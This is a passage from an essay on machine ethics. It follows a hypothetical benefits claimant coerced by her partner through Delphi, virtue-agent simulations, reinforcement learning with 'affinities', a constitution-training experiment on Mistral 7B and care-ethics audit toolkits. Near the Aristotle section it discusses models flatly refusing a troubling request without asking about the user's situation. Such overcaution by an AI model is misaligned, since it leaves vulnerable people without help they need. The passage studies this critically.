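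Now suppose Hal has taken the insulin and we ask whether he owes Carla the price. Carla appeals to the value of property, arguing that he must pay because the insulin was hers. Hal appeals to the value of life, arguing that he need not pay because he then couldn't buy next week's insulin. The two arguments attack each other, and he owes her the money only if property ranks above life. But if Hal has savings, his argument fails under either ranking, and he has to pay. For an audience that puts life first, his poverty therefore cancels a debt that a richer man would owe.

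This handles hardship more precisely than a general discount for being poor, because Hal's poverty counts only where it affects an argument. Default logic can produce similar results by ranking rules. Ranking values settles many conflicts with one ordering, but it can be too blunt. In this simple version, an audience that puts life first would let a tiny risk to someone's life outweigh the loss of another family's home.

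Ranking life above property can also fail to settle a case. If Carla has only one dose left and needs it tonight, Hal would threaten her life by taking it to save his own. The arguments for and against taking it then both rest on life, so someone would have to treat Hal's life and Carla's life as separate values and rank those.

The agency could represent Mara's case in the same way. The argument for the penalty would rest on protecting public money, and the argument that her partner threatened her on fairness. An official could reply that she might have told the agency the truth the next day, and Mara could answer that her partner reads her messages. Each reply would be linked to the argument it attacks, so the diagram would connect the threat to the signature. But somebody has to enter each argument. If nobody at the agency knows about her partner, nothing attacks the argument for the penalty,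 so it wins under every ordering of the values.

### What Delphi learned from a crowd

Delphi is a language model that takes ordinary sentences as input and predicts people's moral verdicts on new situations. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented it in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* as an experiment in teaching machines everyday moral sense. They trained it on existing collections of everyday situations, combined with people's verdicts on them. General-purpose chatbots have since become much more capable, so Delphi is best read as a historical test of what a machine can learn from a very large number of cases.

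Delphi's judgments matched the human ones on 92.8% of unseen examples, compared with 60.2% for OpenAI's GPT-3. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025) by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, reports 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi because the test examples came from the same collection as its training examples. Giving GPT-3 some examples of the task raised its score to 82.8%, so part of the gap came from the lack of examples showing what kind of answer was expected.

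Extra context often changed Delphi's verdicts sensibly. Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi judged killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. It judged ignoring a phone call from your parents rude, but ignoring a call from parents who had abandoned you okay. The phone call examples matter most here because they differ only in whether the parents abandoned their child years ago. A system that adds up future pleasure would not count that abandonment directly.

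Jiang and colleagues tested this more systematically with 259 situations of varying complexity. When they added context to a simple situation, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction as people's, and in 74.5% of cases it also matched the size of the change. This is good evidence that a system can learn some of what Dancy describes without anyone listing the exceptions. But the test was small, and the researchers wrote the situations themselves.

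Other tests were less encouraging. A project in AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment (2024 Mar)* (2024) edited descriptions so that the correct label changed, sometimes by altering only three to five words. Accuracy fell from 99.8% to as low as 51%. Coercion can be described in an edit that short, such as "because he threatened me". Delphi also had trouble with actions that might be illegal, and Discover Magazine's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* gives stealing money to feed your hungry children as a difficult example. Mara's false claim is a similar case, because it is a crime and the excuse depends on her situation.

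### Whose judgment the average reflects

In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) object to the whole project. Delphi's designers described it as a model of what people judge, but it tells the user "it's wrong", whereas a survey would report, for example, that 70% of respondents think so. Talat and colleagues argue that this makes Delphi prescriptive, and that it treats the average opinion as the correct one.

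Talat and colleagues compare averaging moral opinions with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was very close to the ox's actual weight, which anyone could check. Averaging moral opinions, by contrast, often just gives the majority's view. In parts of Europe, for example, a majority may be hostile to Roma people, and a model that learned from them could repeat their views as moral common sense. They add that societies improve their ethics through argument, and nobody can argue with Delphi or hold it responsible.

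The objection is especially serious for people whose circumstances most others haven't experienced. Suppose one person in ten understands that "my partner told me to sign" can describe a threat. If three randomly chosen people vote on Mara's case, the chance that at least two of them understand this, and so form a majority, is only 2.8%. A model that reported the spread of opinion would preserve the disagreement, but its output still wouldn't show the user that the one person in ten was right.

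Jiang and colleagues give a reasonable defence of starting from ordinary people's judgments. If researchers write the principles instead, they choose them according to their own values. Jiang and colleagues accept that crowds have prejudices, and propose correcting these with principles of justice, following the philosopher John Rawls. They say that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions.

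Their own tests show why Delphi needed correction. They combined 38 human rights with 213 social identities to make 8,094 statements, such as that poor people have the right to own property. Delphi rejected 1.3% of the statements overall but 6.07% of those about economic groups, with the strongest bias against poor, homeless and lower-class people. Adding "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property", cut the overall rejection rate to 0.2%. The original rejections may partly reflect how often poor people's rights go unmet, but someone asking for moral advice could easily read them as denying those rights.

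The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* describes a subtler problem. Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, and also approved $15,000 and $15 million. It rejected only $15 billion. None of these questions included the parent's income, so a parent behind on the rent would get the same approval for spending $15,000 as a wealthy one, unless they mentioned their finances.

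### Cases the system has never seen

Delphi could take a sentence about Mara's partner into account, but it wasn't designed to ask whether she had a partner. It answered whatever the user typed with a yes or no or a short verdict. Talat and colleagues call this judging in a vacuum, because the text supplies the only context. Guarini's network and the arguments about Hal depend even more on whoever prepares the case. All three can weigh a circumstance, and Delphi made encoding one much easier, but none would detect that Mara had left out the threat. The project in AI Safety Fundamentals recommends training models to ask for context, which would address this directly.

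Asking about someone's history only helps if the system can use the answer, which is harder when the history is rare. A program in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* decided dilemmas, such as whether to throw a bomb, by comparing them with cases it had already seen. One matching case was usually enough for it to answer correctly. That is encouraging for Mara if the agency has recorded even one similar claimant and judged her fairly. But if the agency penalised that claimant because nobody asked about her husband, the program would learn from her case to penalise Mara too.

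Larger collections of training examples help less than their size suggests. Jiang and colleagues found that Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of its training examples, and 93.2% with all of them. A few common patterns probably account for most everyday judgments, while unusual situations need far more data. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how well a system handles unusual situations. If ten of every 1,000 test cases involve a threat, a system could get all ten wrong and still score 99%.

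It also matters who judged the cases. Delphi's judgments came mainly from educated white crowdworkers in the United States, and many of the situations came from Reddit, whose users are younger and more often male than the general population. Educated white people may also have been poor or abused, so we can't tell from these demographics how many of the judges had lived through anything like Mara's situation. Researchers could recruit more people who have, but that would mean asking survivors to judge possibly hundreds of descriptions of abuse for a crowdworker's pay.

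## Would a machine modelled on good character handle circumstances better?

An agency could model its system on one very good caseworker instead of training it on a crowd's verdicts, as Delphi's designers did. She might notice that Mara looks at her partner before answering each question, find an excuse to see Mara alone and ask how she came to sign the form. No regulation requires the caseworker to do this. Virtue ethicists would say she has practical wisdom, and some machine ethicists hope to build machines with something like it.

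In Rosalind Hursthouse's version of virtue ethics, an action is right if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. Her test already refers to circumstances, so nobody has to add an exception for threats. Virtue ethics also gives experience a large role. Aristotle thought young people couldn't have practical wisdom because it requires familiarity with particular cases. Stenseke describes a resulting hope in machine ethics that a machine that keeps learning might pick up the details of human norms where fixed rules and utility calculations fail.

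A programmer can't learn from Hursthouse's test what the virtuous person would notice. She also offers rules based on the virtues, such as "do what is just", but an official who doesn't know about the threat may think that penalising Mara is just.

A machine could instead imitate good people. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) surveys earlier work, including a formal model in which a machine comes to admire people whose actions repeatedly please it, and then copies them. An action pleases the machine if it achieves one of the machine's goals. If the agency's system had the goal of recovering money, it would admire and copy the caseworkers who regularly recovered it, however harshly they treated people.

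### Learning courage on an island

Stenseke prefers to start from a goal. He calls it eudaimonia, the Greek word for flourishing, and treats virtues as the traits that help an agent achieve it. His design has six parts, which an agent would use as follows when another agent is drowning:

1. An input network classifies the situation and passes it to the relevant virtue, here courage.
2. The virtue network decides whether to attempt a rescue.
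3. The agent acts.
4. An outcome network classifies what happened, for example that the other agents praised the rescuer.
5. A reward system checks whether this brought the agent closer to its goal.
6. A learning system strengthens or weakens the virtue accordingly.

Stenseke tested a simple version in a simulation called BridgeWorld. A hundred agents live on a central island and cross bridges each day to look for food on four other islands. Only one of the four has food at any time. An agent that finds it gains 1.25 units of energy, and every agent uses 1 unit a day. On each outward crossing, an agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water. Agents can ask each other where the food is, call for help when they fall in and beg for food.

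Each agent has three virtues (honesty, courage and generosity), each represented by a number between −1 and 1. An agent tells the truth if its honesty is above 0 and gives food if its generosity is above 0. It attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than the strength of the current, which also varies between −1 and 1. The stronger the current, the more likely both agents are to drown.

Suppose an agent has courage of 0.3 and the current is 0.1. The agent jumps in, and both survive. If its goal is to win praise and avoid blame, the praise raises its courage to 0.4. If its goal is purely selfish, the risk it took counts against the action, and its courage falls to 0.2. It would then ignore a call for help in a current of 0.25.

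The learning rule seems to go wrong for timid agents. As Stenseke describes it, success raises a positive number and lowers a negative one. An agent with courage of −0.5 will attempt a rescue in a very calm current of −0.8. If the others praise it, its courage drops to −0.6, so the praise makes it less likely to attempt another rescue.

Stenseke ran each version of the simulation ten times, for 1,000 days per run. He compared agents that learned with agents that did not. Even without learning, agents changed from one generation to the next, because new agents inherited the average of two living agents' virtues. In some versions, agents could also copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same goal.

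| Agents' goal | Death rate compared with no learning | With copying of successful agents |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 24% higher | 66% higher |
| Praise and blame | 10% lower | 7% lower |
| Mixture of selfish and selfless | 25% lower | 26% lower |

The mixture did best because selfish agents let people drown, while agents whose goal is praise take reckless risks and give away food they need. Praise and blame had a small advantage over no learning, but this is weak evidence because the death rate without learning varied a lot between runs. The results for selfish agents are more instructive, because these agents learned from experience as readily as the others and copied successful role models, yet more of them died. Learning made the agents better at pursuing a goal that Stenseke had chosen, but gave them no way to judge whether the goal was good.

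Stenseke considers the objection that his approach is consequentialism in disguise, since outcomes drive the learning. He answers that the agent's character produces its actions, and outcomes only shape that character over time. This describes the design fairly, but he still evaluates characters in the experiment by how many agents die. He acknowledges that this measure can miss justice and respect.

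### What the islanders know about each other

When one agent in BridgeWorld begs another for food, the second checks only whether its own generosity is above 0, not how hungry either of them is. A generous agent with 2 units of energy will give 1.25 to a beggar that still has 5, and starve at its next meal. Aristotle's generous person gives the right amount to the right people, but generosity in BridgeWorld determines only whether an agent gives.

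Hunger does affect who begs. (Stenseke writes that hungry, selfish agents beg more, but his printed formula multiplies hunger by generosity, which would make generous agents beg more.) But nothing in the simulation resembles Mara's history. If one agent starves because another lied to it about the food and a second starves through bad luck, a potential giver treats them the same way. The simulation also has no coercion, because no agent can threaten another.

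Some of this would be easy to fix. Stenseke could let givers see the beggar's energy, or add a record of who had lied to whom. Making the agents notice which facts matter would be harder. In his general design, the input network does this, and he compares it to the part of practical wisdom involved in understanding a situation. In the simulation, each kind of event goes straight to one virtue, so no agent has to work out whether a situation calls for courage or honesty. Mara's case would call for several virtues at once, because the agency owes honesty to the taxpayers, fairness to Dev, whose payment is waiting, and compassion to Mara. Stenseke says his model leaves out such conflicts.

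Training the agency's system on praise and blame would also be risky. Mara is afraid to complain, so the system might receive no blame for penalising her wrongly. If the agency waived the penalty, an auditor who saw only the false signature might well object. From this feedback, the system would learn to be harsh to people who are too afraid to complain.

In his doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) concludes that designers should work from the bottom up and pay close attention to the human practice in which a machine will operate. Before choosing a list of virtues for a benefits agency's machine, designers would study how good caseworkers discover that someone is under threat.

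### Bribery and a sick child in *Papers, Please*

BridgeWorld contains hardly any human life, and video games can show more of it. In *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022) propose training machines on role-playing games such as *Papers, Please*. The player works as an immigration officer in the fictional country of Arstotzka, checking documents and deciding whom to let in, and some entrants offer bribes. The officer earns a salary for correct decisions, which pays for rent, food and heating. If the officer earns too little, the family becomes hungry and sick, and eventually someone dies.

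Vishwanath and colleagues like that the moral problem builds up gradually. Many games present a dilemma as a single scripted choice, whereas the officer may process dozens of people before it becomes clear what the job is doing to them or to the officer. Poverty also creates some of the pressure. An officer who takes a bribe to heat a sick child's bedroom is in a similar position to the hungry claimant who signs a false form for £200.

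To the usual rewards of reinforcement learning, Vishwanath and colleagues suggest adding what they call an affinity, a preferred pattern of behaviour that the program should stay close to. Their comparison is a delivery van that prefers right turns because they are safer. It still reaches its destination, but not always by the shortest route. The program maximises

expected reward − λ × distance from the preferred pattern

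where λ (lambda) is a number that sets how much the pattern matters. The distance is the average squared difference between how often the program takes each action and how often the pattern says it should.

Suppose the officer can only accept or reject a bribe, and an honest officer would accept 5% of the time. If p is the chance that the program accepts and b is what the bribe is worth to it, the program maximises pb − λ(p − 0.05)². The best value of p is 0.05 + b/(2λ), up to a maximum of 1. For a bribe worth 1, the results are:

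| λ | Chance of accepting the bribe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 5.5% |

With λ at 10, a bribe worth 10 instead of 1 brings the chance back up to 55%. An honest character of this kind can therefore be bribed, and the designer's choice of λ determines how large the bribe must be.

The proposal includes one circumstance that matters in Mara's life, a sick relative, but the relative is the officer's. Vishwanath and colleagues suggest that the preferred pattern could depend on the situation, so the officer, who makes the decision, might consider bravery 50% of the time when a relative is sick and more often when a relative is dying. The people at the window are in Mara's position, and the paper's simplified version of the game includes no facts about their lives. Its situations are the office, a restaurant and home, and its actions include feeding the family, heating the house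 and letting someone in.

The agency could reverse the roles and make the claimant's situation the input. Suppose its preferred pattern waives the penalty 90% of the time when there is a record of a threat. If the system follows this pattern exactly, 100 out of every 1,000 threatened claimants will still pay, even if nothing distinguishes them from the other 900. A good caseworker might also waive 90% of these penalties, but she would have a reason for each one she kept, such as a threat that turned out to be trivial. A system can match her overall rate much more easily than her choice of which penalties to waive.

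Vishwanath and colleagues state that their program would not understand immigration, family, compassion or food, and argue that it doesn't have to. It receives numbers and produces numbers. This may be enough for weighing a circumstance, since a program can give a recorded threat the right effect without knowing what fear is like. It seems much less adequate for noticing a circumstance, because somebody still has to supply the numbers.

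### A roadmap from 2025

Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, describe a later experiment with affinities in a game modelled on *Papers, Please*. The program's behaviour moved towards the virtuous pattern as λ increased, much as the formula predicts. They list several limits: the experiment involved a single agent in a very simple world, the designers fixed the chance of arrest, and the results depended heavily on the choice of λ and the pattern.

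Their roadmap combines affinities with three other ideas. Programs could learn socially, by watching people or other programs that behave fairly well. Designers could keep several goals separate instead of adding them into one score. They could also draw on more moral traditions, including Confucian ideas about the duties of a role and the Daoist preference for minimal intervention. The Daoist idea suits casework quite well. If the agency isn't sure who opens Mara's post, it should prefer a step it can reverse, such as waiting a week and phoning her at work, to sending a letter it can't take back.

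Keeping goals separate would help the agency see what it is trading away. Suppose one policy recovers £900,000 a year and leaves 50 families without food, a second recovers £700,000 and leaves 10, and a third recovers £600,000 and leaves 30. The third is worse than the second on both counts, so the agency can discard it. To choose between the first two, somebody still has to judge whether recovering an extra £200,000 a year justifies leaving 40 more families without food.

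Ghasemi and Crowley also suggest a test of character. A virtuous disposition should persist when incentives change, so researchers can train a program, reverse its rewards and see whether its behaviour holds. The agency could check whether a system that is lenient towards threatened claimants stays lenient after managers start rewarding it for recovering money. This is a good test of stability, but a system that was lenient towards everyone would pass it easily, so the agency would also need to test whether the system responds to differences in claimants' circumstances.

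The roadmap ends with a design that combines moral theories. A filter first blocks any action that breaks a non-negotiable rule. A router then uses the context to send the decision to either a virtue-based program or a utilitarian one. If the agency's non-negotiable rules include "never waive a penalty for a false signature", the filter will block a waiver for Mara before the virtue-based program can consider it. If her case does get through, the router has to recognise that it calls for compassion rather than a calculation of costs, as the good caseworker does when she notices Mara looking at her partner. The design gives that skill its own component, and Ghasemi and Crowley hope social learning will supply it, but they offer the architecture as a conceptual framework and report no test of it.

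None of these projects has used information about abuse or coercion in the life of the person being judged. They are early work, and we can't infer much about whether virtue ethics could help Mara from a program that has learned to share food on an island.

### Training a language model on Aristotle

Developers can also build a character into a language model by describing it in prose. In June 2026, *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* reported an experiment with four constitutions of ten articles each. One was consequentialist, one was deontological and one drew on Aristotle's account of the virtues. The fourth, based on Aristotle's account of the natural slave, described a subordinate assistant that leaves ultimate goals to humans.

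The researchers started with Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, and trained it to be helpful without any safety training. They then collected harmful requests, such as how to ruin a co-worker's reputation. A much larger model criticised and rewrote the small model's answers over several rounds, using one constitution as its guide. The researchers trained a copy of the small model on 500 rewritten answers mixed with 500 ordinary helpful ones, and repeated this for each constitution.

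The researchers gave some copies harmful requests of many kinds. They gave others only requests involving harassment or only requests involving illegal acts, to check whether good behaviour would spread to other areas. They tested every copy on 240 harmful requests and used another language model to judge the answers. The original helpful model gave harmful answers 92.1% of the time.

| Constitution | Trained on many kinds of request | Trained on harassment only | Trained on illegal acts only |
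|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Duty | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequences | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordination | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

The version with the Aristotelian constitution was the safest after broad training. After training on harassment alone, it was less safe than the consequentialist version, and it gave harmful answers to 44.3% of requests about chemical and biological dangers, compared with 31.9% for the consequentialist version.

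It is also doubtful that virtue ethics explains the good result. The researchers asked each model whether it would endorse various moral statements. Broad training on the consequentialist constitution raised agreement with utilitarian statements from 61% to 82% and cut agreement with deontological ones from 63% to 13%, so that model had clearly taken on a moral outlook. Broad training on the Aristotelian constitution barely changed agreement with virtue-ethical statements, which went from 93% to 90%. The original model had agreed with most of these statements even though it would help with almost any harmful request. A model can agree that one should develop courage and wisdom and still explain how to spread rumours about a colleague.

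The test rewards a model for refusing, and that matters more for Mara. All four versions refused the request about the co-worker's reputation, each with its own kind of reason. The Aristotelian answer cited honesty and integrity, and advised the user to take any real concerns through the proper channels. None of the four final answers included a question about why the user wanted to do it. Perhaps the co-worker had been harassing her for months and nobody believed her. If Mara asked how to fill in a false claim because her partner would beat her otherwise, a flat refusal would count as safe.

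The Aristotelian constitution may be partly responsible. It requires the assistant to judge what is fitting in context and forbids it to exploit vulnerability, but no article requires it to find out about a user's situation. Its list of virtues doesn't include compassion or kindness. The assistant's ultimate good is its own excellent reasoning, which it exercises in helping people. A different virtue-ethical constitution could put compassion first and instruct the model to ask what lies behind a troubling request. The experiment tested one rather cold version of virtue ethics on a task where people's circumstances hardly came up, so it doesn't show that virtue ethics is a poor guide to treating people like Mara.

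### Can a machine learn what a threat is without living among people?

Some philosophers think that choosing better inputs or articles would not be enough to solve the problem. Graff argues that moral sensitivity, the ability to see which features of a situation matter, is a skill that nobody can fully write down, and that it depends on a shared form of life. People learn what counts as a threat by growing up among others who get angry, make promises and depend on each other. Someone with that background can immediately recognise "You know what happens when you annoy me" as a threat. A machine that has only seen labelled examples might generalise from them in strange ways, for instance by treating every mention of an annoyed partner as coercion.

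This objection is very convincing against Stenseke's islanders, which share almost nothing with us. It is harder to apply to language models, which have never feared anyone but have learned from an enormous record of what frightened people write and how others respond. That may be enough to recognise most veiled threats, or it may fail for people whose lives are rarely written about. Experiments can help answer this question, which philosophy can't settle.

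Graff allows that machines may still be used in restricted public domains, where moral sensitivity matters less. A benefits agency looks like such a domain, since its rules are public and it chooses among a few possible decisions. Most overpayments probably are routine, but Mara's file also looks routine until somebody asks about her partner. A machine confined to routine cases would have to recognise which cases are not routine, and that takes some of the moral sensitivity it is assumed to lack.

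### Adam's app and the authority of experience

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, raises a problem that better training could not fix. He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita and begins with an invented case. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. If they stop, his organs could save three people. Adam installs an app that very accurately reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

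Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage, and Charles, who follows an engineer's advice about his car. Brian and Charles behave sensibly, while Adam seems shallow. Anyone competent could do Brian's calculation for him, but Adam has to resolve his dilemma himself. If he later decides that the choice was wrong, he will feel remorse for his own decision, and it will be no comfort that his app was usually right.

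Sparrow accepts that people should sometimes ask for moral advice, and that anyone can give some kinds of it. A doctor can tell Adam what his father's life would be like, and a lecturer can explain expected utility. But Sparrow thinks the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar dilemma, because the force of a moral claim depends partly on the life of the person who makes it. If a woman who once signed false forms for a violent husband tells Mara that she has nothing to be ashamed of, Mara may believe her. The same sentence would have less force coming from a chatbot, because it hasn't lived through anything like that.

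I think Sparrow is right about this, and it is a good reason for a chatbot to put Mara in touch with other survivors if she can contact them safely. But much of what Mara needs doesn't depend on the adviser's authority. She may not know that the law or the agency could treat a threat as an excuse, or that other people would call what is happening to her abuse. Sparrow accepts that facts and new ways of understanding a situation can come from any source. Even if its sympathy means nothing, a chatbot could help her by asking, "Were you afraid of what would happen if you refused?"

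The agency's decision also differs from Adam's. Mara's penalty should not depend on which official faces the dilemma, since two claimants who signed under the same threat should get the same result. Sparrow says that an algorithm deciding whether to foreclose on a mortgage should ideally take account of how foreclosure would affect the owners. Although he doubts that machines can be moral, he can consistently want them to receive the morally relevant facts.

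His point about remorse is harder to answer. Suppose the agency wrongly penalises Mara and her partner beats her when he opens the letter. A caseworker who had made the decision could be horrified, apologise and handle the next case differently because of what she had done. If a machine had made the decision, engineers could correct the error, but perhaps nobody would feel that they had done this to Mara. An agency can reduce this risk by requiring a named official to read the file and take the decision as their own, provided the official has enough time to consider the case.

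## What do care ethics and trauma-informed design offer?

A named official can read Mara's file carefully and still penalise her wrongly if whoever designed the file assumed that claimants sign forms freely. Some critics think much AI ethics research starts from assumptions like that. They say researchers discuss fairness or harm in general and leave out the people whom institutions already treat badly. Care ethicists and trauma-informed designers try to start with those people. Care ethicists begin from dependence and particular needs, while trauma-informed designers assume that some users have been through something terrible.

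### How abstract is AI ethics?

In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) analysed 526 of the 535 papers published from 2018 to 2021 at FAccT and AIES, two leading conferences on AI ethics. Annotators read each paper's abstract, introduction and closing sections. They labelled a paper concrete if it dealt with an existing application or particular people, and abstract if it relied on universal principles, thought experiments or mathematical definitions without that context. They also recorded how seriously each paper discussed systems that harm some groups more than others.

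The results only partly support the critics. Of the papers, 52% were concrete, and the share rose from 41% in 2018 to 59% in 2021. The neglect of unequal harm was clearer. About 40% of papers did not mention any effect on individuals or groups, and another 31% mentioned unequal harm only in passing. However, the share with no mention fell from 61% in 2018 to 29% in 2021. Most papers at these conferences concern fairness, so the counts are only indirect evidence about people who build artificial moral agents.

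Birhane and colleagues also note that one of the papers modelled the effects of affirmative action in college admissions but set aside past inequity, which is the reason many people support affirmative action. Many others used data from COMPAS, an American score that predicts whether someone will reoffend. They examined how to make the predictions fairer, but not why the justice system treats some people as more likely to offend. Mara's agency could make the same mistake if it checked that its penalty formula was equally accurate for men and women but still charged everyone who signed under threat.

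Some of the labels are debatable. One project predicted rearrests to prepare social services for the people concerned, but Birhane and colleagues rated it "inadequate" because it paid too little attention to racism and class in the justice system. Pairs of annotators agreed closely, but they belonged to one team, and outsiders might not share their standard.

Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, suggests why researchers drift towards abstraction. The philosopher Charles Mills used "ideal theory" for moral theory that concentrates on idealised people and institutions and neglects actual ones. Mills thought such theorists overlook exploitation and coercion, and that privileged people are the least likely to notice this because their own lives come closest to the ideal. Estrada applies this to AI ethics, where researchers come from many disciplines. A philosopher and a programmer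 can quickly agree that fairness is good and start building something, but working out what fairness requires in a dozen real cases takes much longer. Many researchers also benefit from the industry's money, which makes it awkward to ask whether a system should exist at all.

This is plausible, but Estrada relies mainly on personal experience of the field and gives no figures. Abstraction also isn't always the problem. "Do not penalise anyone who signed under threat" is an abstract rule, and it helps Mara. She is harmed by the false assumption that claimants have their own bank cards and nobody standing over them.

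### Gilligan, Tronto and the five phases of care

*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (Villegas-Galaviz and Martin, 2023) recounts the dispute in psychology from which care ethics grew. Lawrence Kohlberg had divided moral development into six stages, based on a study that followed 84 boys for 20 years. Women's judgments often seemed to belong to the third stage, in which being good means helping and pleasing others. Carol Gilligan replied that Kohlberg could not claim a scale built on boys was universal. In her book *In a Different Voice*, she described people who approach a moral problem by asking how to respond to needs and maintain relationships, instead of seeing it as a conflict between rights. She and later care ethicists deny that only women think this way.

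Viewed as a conflict of rights, the case is a dispute between Mara and the agency about money. A care ethicist would first ask who depends on whom. Mara depends on the agency for her rent and on her partner for food, and a penalty could make her depend on him even more.

The political theorist Joan Tronto turned this outlook into something an institution can check. She divided care into four phases and later added a fifth, each with its own moral quality, as Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*. In Mara's case, the phases could go like this:

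1. **Caring about (attentiveness).** A caseworker notices that Mara's partner answers every question for her.
2. **Taking care of (responsibility).** The caseworker decides that finding out why is part of her job.
3. **Caregiving (competence).** She phones Mara at work, learns about the threat, waives the penalty and arranges to pay the benefit into a new account.
4. **Care-receiving (responsiveness).** She asks how this is working. Mara says her partner will find the bank's letters, so they change the arrangement.
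5. **Caring with (trust and solidarity).** Taxpayers fund refuges, and claimants help decide how the agency contacts people.

The phases make it easier to say where an agency failed. If a caseworker ticks the box for domestic abuse and nobody acts on it, the agency has noticed the need but not taken responsibility for it. None of the systems described so far would carry out the fourth phase for Mara, because each stops once it has reached a verdict. Even if a waiver is the right decision, it could still lead to her being beaten. Tronto is also strict about results, and would not excuse an incompetent carer who cited a code of professional ethics.

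Care ethics is less helpful on blame. Tronto's phases would lead a caseworker to notice the threat against Mara, since she needs protection from it, but they don't settle whether the threat excuses her. To decide that, the agency would need a separate view of excuses, as a utilitarian would.

### Who is supposed to care?

Few people who apply care ethics to AI propose a machine that calculates what care requires. Aimee van Wynsberghe, who studies the ethics of robots, uses Tronto's first four qualities as values for designers to promote. She combines them with value-sensitive design, in which designers build moral values into a technology from the start. Pirni and colleagues mention RIBA, a robot that moves patients. Its designers could ask whether a nurse would still look at the patient's face during the move, and whether the patient could tell the robot to slow down. Van Wynsberghe's approach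 guides the people who design both the robot and the practice it will join. If Mara's agency used it before replacing interviews with an online form, someone might point out that the interview was where the caseworker saw Mara glance at her partner.

Villegas-Galaviz and Martin argue that AI increases "moral distance", which makes it easier for the people who make and use AI systems to treat others badly. Some of this distance comes from space, time and culture. The rest comes from bureaucracy, when people defer to a superior or a machine, handle only a small part of a process, or cling to a rule regardless of the case. Their main example is Amazon's system for rating delivery drivers and firing them by email. It fired a mother who had been told through the company's app that she was doing a "great" job, whereas a manager would at least have had to speak to her.

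To reduce the distance, Villegas-Galaviz and Martin ask developers and managers to think about people's relationships, circumstances, vulnerabilities and voices. A university might learn, for example, that an applicant has low grades because she looks after a sick parent. They insist that these four ideas are not a checklist, so the ideas would guide the university's thinking rather than directly determine a program's output.

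Their paper is conceptual and does not measure whether officials become harsher when they use AI. The Dutch childcare affair suggests that bureaucratic distance can do great damage even when software plays only a small part. Distance can also protect people. Villegas-Galaviz and Martin accept that it can reduce favouritism, and Mara might find it easier to type "he makes me sign things" than to say it to an official's face.

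*Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, a project of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, takes Tronto's ideas furthest from the individual case. Audrey Tang and Caroline Green, who present the project, keep Tronto's attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness, and add solidarity and symbiosis. They use "symbiosis" to mean that communities should own and shape AI as a shared good, with a sense of what is enough. They want AI systems to help people with different views cooperate, and they cite vTaiwan, a platform for public participation in policy. Claimants could use a similar platform to tell the agency that its letters put people in danger. The proposal is mostly about how communities govern AI, and it offers no way to decide Mara's penalty. The Institute calls it an invitation, not a finished framework, and a complement to existing work on alignment.

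### An audit for services that may traumatise people

Trauma-informed practice, which began in human services, requires staff to understand what trauma does and recognise its signs. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, has adapted the approach for AI. In its *Trauma-informed AI* project, researchers set out to create an audit framework for judging whether an AI system's decisions could traumatise or re-traumatise people. They planned to try the framework on child and family services, domestic violence services and welfare payments.

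The first version of the toolkit appeared in May 2024. It has 100 questions for organisations to consider, in categories that include empowerment and choice, collaboration, trust and transparency, and safety, according to ADM+S's *Novel algorithmic assessment toolkit to guide the development of AI systems* (2024). One reason for the project, according to its leader, Paul Henman, was Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that used averaged income figures to demand repayments from people on welfare, many of whom owed nothing.

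In *Building a trauma-informed algorithmic assessment toolkit*, Maitra, Sleep and colleagues (2024) describe their toolkit as an exercise in reflection, unlike ordinary risk assessments and audits, that staff can do at any stage from the first idea to the evaluation of a running service. The researchers drew on the principles of trauma-informed care, case studies of harm from AI and workshops with service providers (ADM+S, *AI is being used in social services*).

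Suppose the staff of Mara's agency used it. They might ask who else could open a claimant's post when they discussed safety, and decide to let every claimant choose between a letter, a text message and a call at work when they discussed choice. Mara could then avoid the letter without telling anyone about the abuse, which matters because disclosure can itself be harmful. The main attraction of trauma-informed design is that the agency protects survivors by changing the service for everyone, so it doesn't have to identify them first.

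The same exercise might not change the penalty. The institution can send a tactful message to a safe number and still demand money from someone who signed under threat. The toolkit guides the institution, and it would affect the decision itself only if staff used their answers to change the formula.

There is also little evidence yet that the toolkit protects anyone. Maitra and colleagues say they piloted it, but they don't report how much harm automated services do or how much an audit prevents. A pilot with staff can show that the questions are usable, but to find out whether they work, researchers would have to compare what happens to claimants in services that use the toolkit and services that don't. Henman, Fay and colleagues released a newer version, *Trauma-Informed AI Assessment Toolkit*, in 2025, and in February 2026 ADM+S (2026) was still looking for organisations to pilot it. ADM+S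 describes the co-designers as professionals from human services. They know a lot about traumatised clients, but a survivor might think of questions they would miss.

### Lessons from anti-trafficking software

Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, studied how ethical concerns can get lost between a discussion of harm and a finished program. They looked at AI systems for work against human trafficking, where almost everyone involved wants to help exploited people. They interviewed 14 people who design, study or govern these systems in police, commercial, research and survivor-support settings, and identified four points at which this can happen.

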